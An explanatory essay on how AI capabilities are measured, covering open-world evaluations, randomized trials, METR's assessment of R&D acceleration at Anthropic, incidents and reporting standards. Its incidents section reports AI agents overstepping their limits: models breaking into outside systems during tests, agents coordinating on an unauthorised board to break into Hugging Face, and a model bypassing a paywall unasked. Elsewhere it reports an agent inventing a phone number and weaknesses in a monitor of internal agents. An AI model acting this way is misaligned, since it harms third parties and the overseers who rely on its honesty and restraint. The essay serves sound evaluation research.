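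Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that knowing it is being tested can't by itself enable an agent to complete a task. That reasoning holds for publishing the app, but the phone number the agent invented is harder to interpret, because they had also told it that they would count avoidable requests for help. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

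A single run shows little about how often an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds once could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere above 5%, because at 5% it would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 20. By the same reasoning, an agent that fails once could have a success rate of up to 95%. One success does show that something is possible, so open-world evaluations are useful for early warning. They are poor evidence that an agent lacks an ability, because one failure shows very little. They are also poor for ranking models, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than two agents do.

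### Trials with people

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by randomly assigning them to work with or without it, as in the laboratory trial with novices. With enough participants, the groups should be about equal in skill and motivation, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the model.

Randomized experiments on AI use have become difficult to run with programmers. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025, and it started a larger experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and some who joined held back tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, in case the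 random draw ruled out using AI.

Both choices removed cases where AI helps most, so the experiment probably understated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Each spent eight hours of active working time trying to make the same script for fine-tuning a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

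The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Fable 5 would make people 2.7 times as fast as they would be alone if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast, but only about 1.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 slowed them by 10%. The pilot also counts only active human hours, which leaves out the time people spend waiting while the model works. Its task was easy to verify, since anyone can time a script. Researchers could use the same design for work that needs expert graders, but they would have to handle disagreement among the graders.

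Developers can also give models jobs that their own staff need done. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, the tasks behind the early time-horizon estimates. METR's tasks are both easier and simpler to check, so realism may not explain the whole gap, and people disagree about what the gap means. The results also depend on which jobs employees hand over. Models will look worse than they would on a typical day's work if employees mostly pass on problems they couldn't solve themselves, and better if employees pass on only what they expect a model to manage.

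Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its Capabilities Index. Someone deciding whether to give a model a particular job would learn more from a trial like this than from the index, though the result might not apply to another organisation.

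Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median worker reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. To answer such a question, a worker has to imagine how the same months would have gone without AI.

### Inside a developer

Some of the best evidence exists only inside AI companies, which use models they have not released. For example, no public benchmark can show how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, although one of the company's capability thresholds depends on that speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate the speedup from inside the company.

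METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how fast the company is improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

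The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes other developers' models, the figure falls to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

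In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for the pace of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues that models improve through better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.

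She raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The agreement is interesting but weak evidence, because her estimate depends on several rough assumptions and theirs depends on impressions.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, a doubling in pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The published scores can't establish whether it has, because a doubling lies well inside METR's confidence interval.

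Access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. There it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

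### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers are left mostly with benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, although METR's inside access was meant to provide evidence beyond such scores. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score near the top of the scale.

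Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Its team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

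One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's case for secrecy goes beyond commercial interest. If METR had published the methods behind the acceleration, other developers could have copied them, which anyone worried about the pace of AI research should want to avoid. But inside access doesn't always lead to such heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with a few stated exceptions, none of the redactions mattered to its conclusions. Rivals probably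 gain less from evidence about whether agents might escape control than from evidence about how to do research faster.

Counting redactions can also give a false impression of openness, because a company can leave evidence out of a report instead of blacking it out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic report from February, had no specific redactions to comment on. But that report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, such as its internal research tests.

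Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment. A regulator with the right to read everything could check METR's conclusion without passing secrets to competitors. The public would still have to trust someone, but would no longer depend on one group whose access the company can end.

Cost is a weaker objection to inside access than secrecy. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Doing the same at five developers four times a year would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen people working full time. Getting five companies to agree and finding qualified people who don't work for any of them would probably be harder than paying for the work.

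Briefer access is easier to arrange but supports weaker conclusions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days to test it and used five tasks. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR said the work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold.

### Incidents

Some behaviour is discovered only when something goes wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

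The tests were meant to measure hacking skill, but they also happened to show how the models behave when they have reason to doubt that they are in a test. This behavior is hard to study on purpose because a convincing imitation of the real world might itself cause harm.

Incidents can also involve combinations that nobody thought to test. In August, two METR staff and one person from the safety group Redwood Research investigated a case in which several OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A benchmark that runs one agent at a time would have missed this coordination. Incidents also happen in everyday work. Anthropic confirmed that during an internal statistics project Claude had bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to get vote counts from the state of Georgia.

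Evidence from incidents arrives late, if at all. Developers must already be running the system, someone has to notice the behaviour and trace it to the model, and the company has to decide to disclose it. Kapoor and colleagues checked on their app-building agent every day but found the invented phone number only when they reviewed the logs. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems.

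A lack of incidents also cannot show that an ability is absent. Suppose a model would do something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, and people would notice one case in ten. After 20,000 tasks, the expected number of noticed cases is 0.2, so there is an 82% chance (e^−0.2) that nobody has noticed any. After a million tasks, having no noticed cases would be strong evidence, but only if people do notice one case in ten and the new tasks resemble the old ones. Some abilities, such as slightly shifting users' opinions, would hardly ever produce a recognisable incident, because they would leave no damaged system or angry owner.

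An incident can also make a system look worse than it is. Reports seldom include the number of similar tasks that went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. A failure caused by a misconfigured test may be rare in normal use.

### What a well-reported claim contains

Better reporting cannot fix all these weaknesses, but it would let readers take them into account. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state exactly what ability they are measuring, record every human intervention, publish the logs and give the cost. They found that almost every published open-world evaluation omitted at least one important detail of this kind.

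Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes similar requests about staff surveys. It recommends that companies publish the wording of the question, how long people spent answering, and the company's own best estimate with its reasons, even if some of those reasons have to be redacted. A company that doesn't consider its survey meaningful should say so or leave the survey out.

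A full claim about a model's ability has five parts. *TasteVal*, the test of choosing AI experiments, gives enough information to fill in all five for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Part of the claim | Claude Opus 5.5 on *TasteVal* |
|---|---|
| Domains tested | Designing and interpreting small experiments on eight AI research tasks with automatic scores |
| Domains not tested | Choosing which problems to work on; projects that last months |
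| Comparison group | The best of at least two experts on each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments |
| Elicitation effort | A fixed coding agent to run the experiments, up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, and an average cost of $282 an attempt |
| Uncertainty | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37 |

A headline that AI has overtaken expert researchers would leave out nearly all of this. Adding it would take almost no effort, because testers already know whom they recruited and what they spent. Filling the gaps it reveals could be very expensive, but a developer doesn't have to pay for a test to say that an ability is untested.

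The list of untested domains is the hardest part to write, since nobody can name every ability a model might have. But a developer can at least name the abilities its conclusion depends on. For example, if it argues that a model couldn't sabotage the developer's research, it should say whether it tested the model's ability to follow a plan for months, to manipulate staff and to hide what it can do.

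Developers may object that such a list would show malicious users where to look. They could publish the general categories and give the details to a regulator, much as METR described the evidence it could not publish. If developers mark a category only as "not tested", readers will at least know they have no grounds for assuming the model is weak or strong there.
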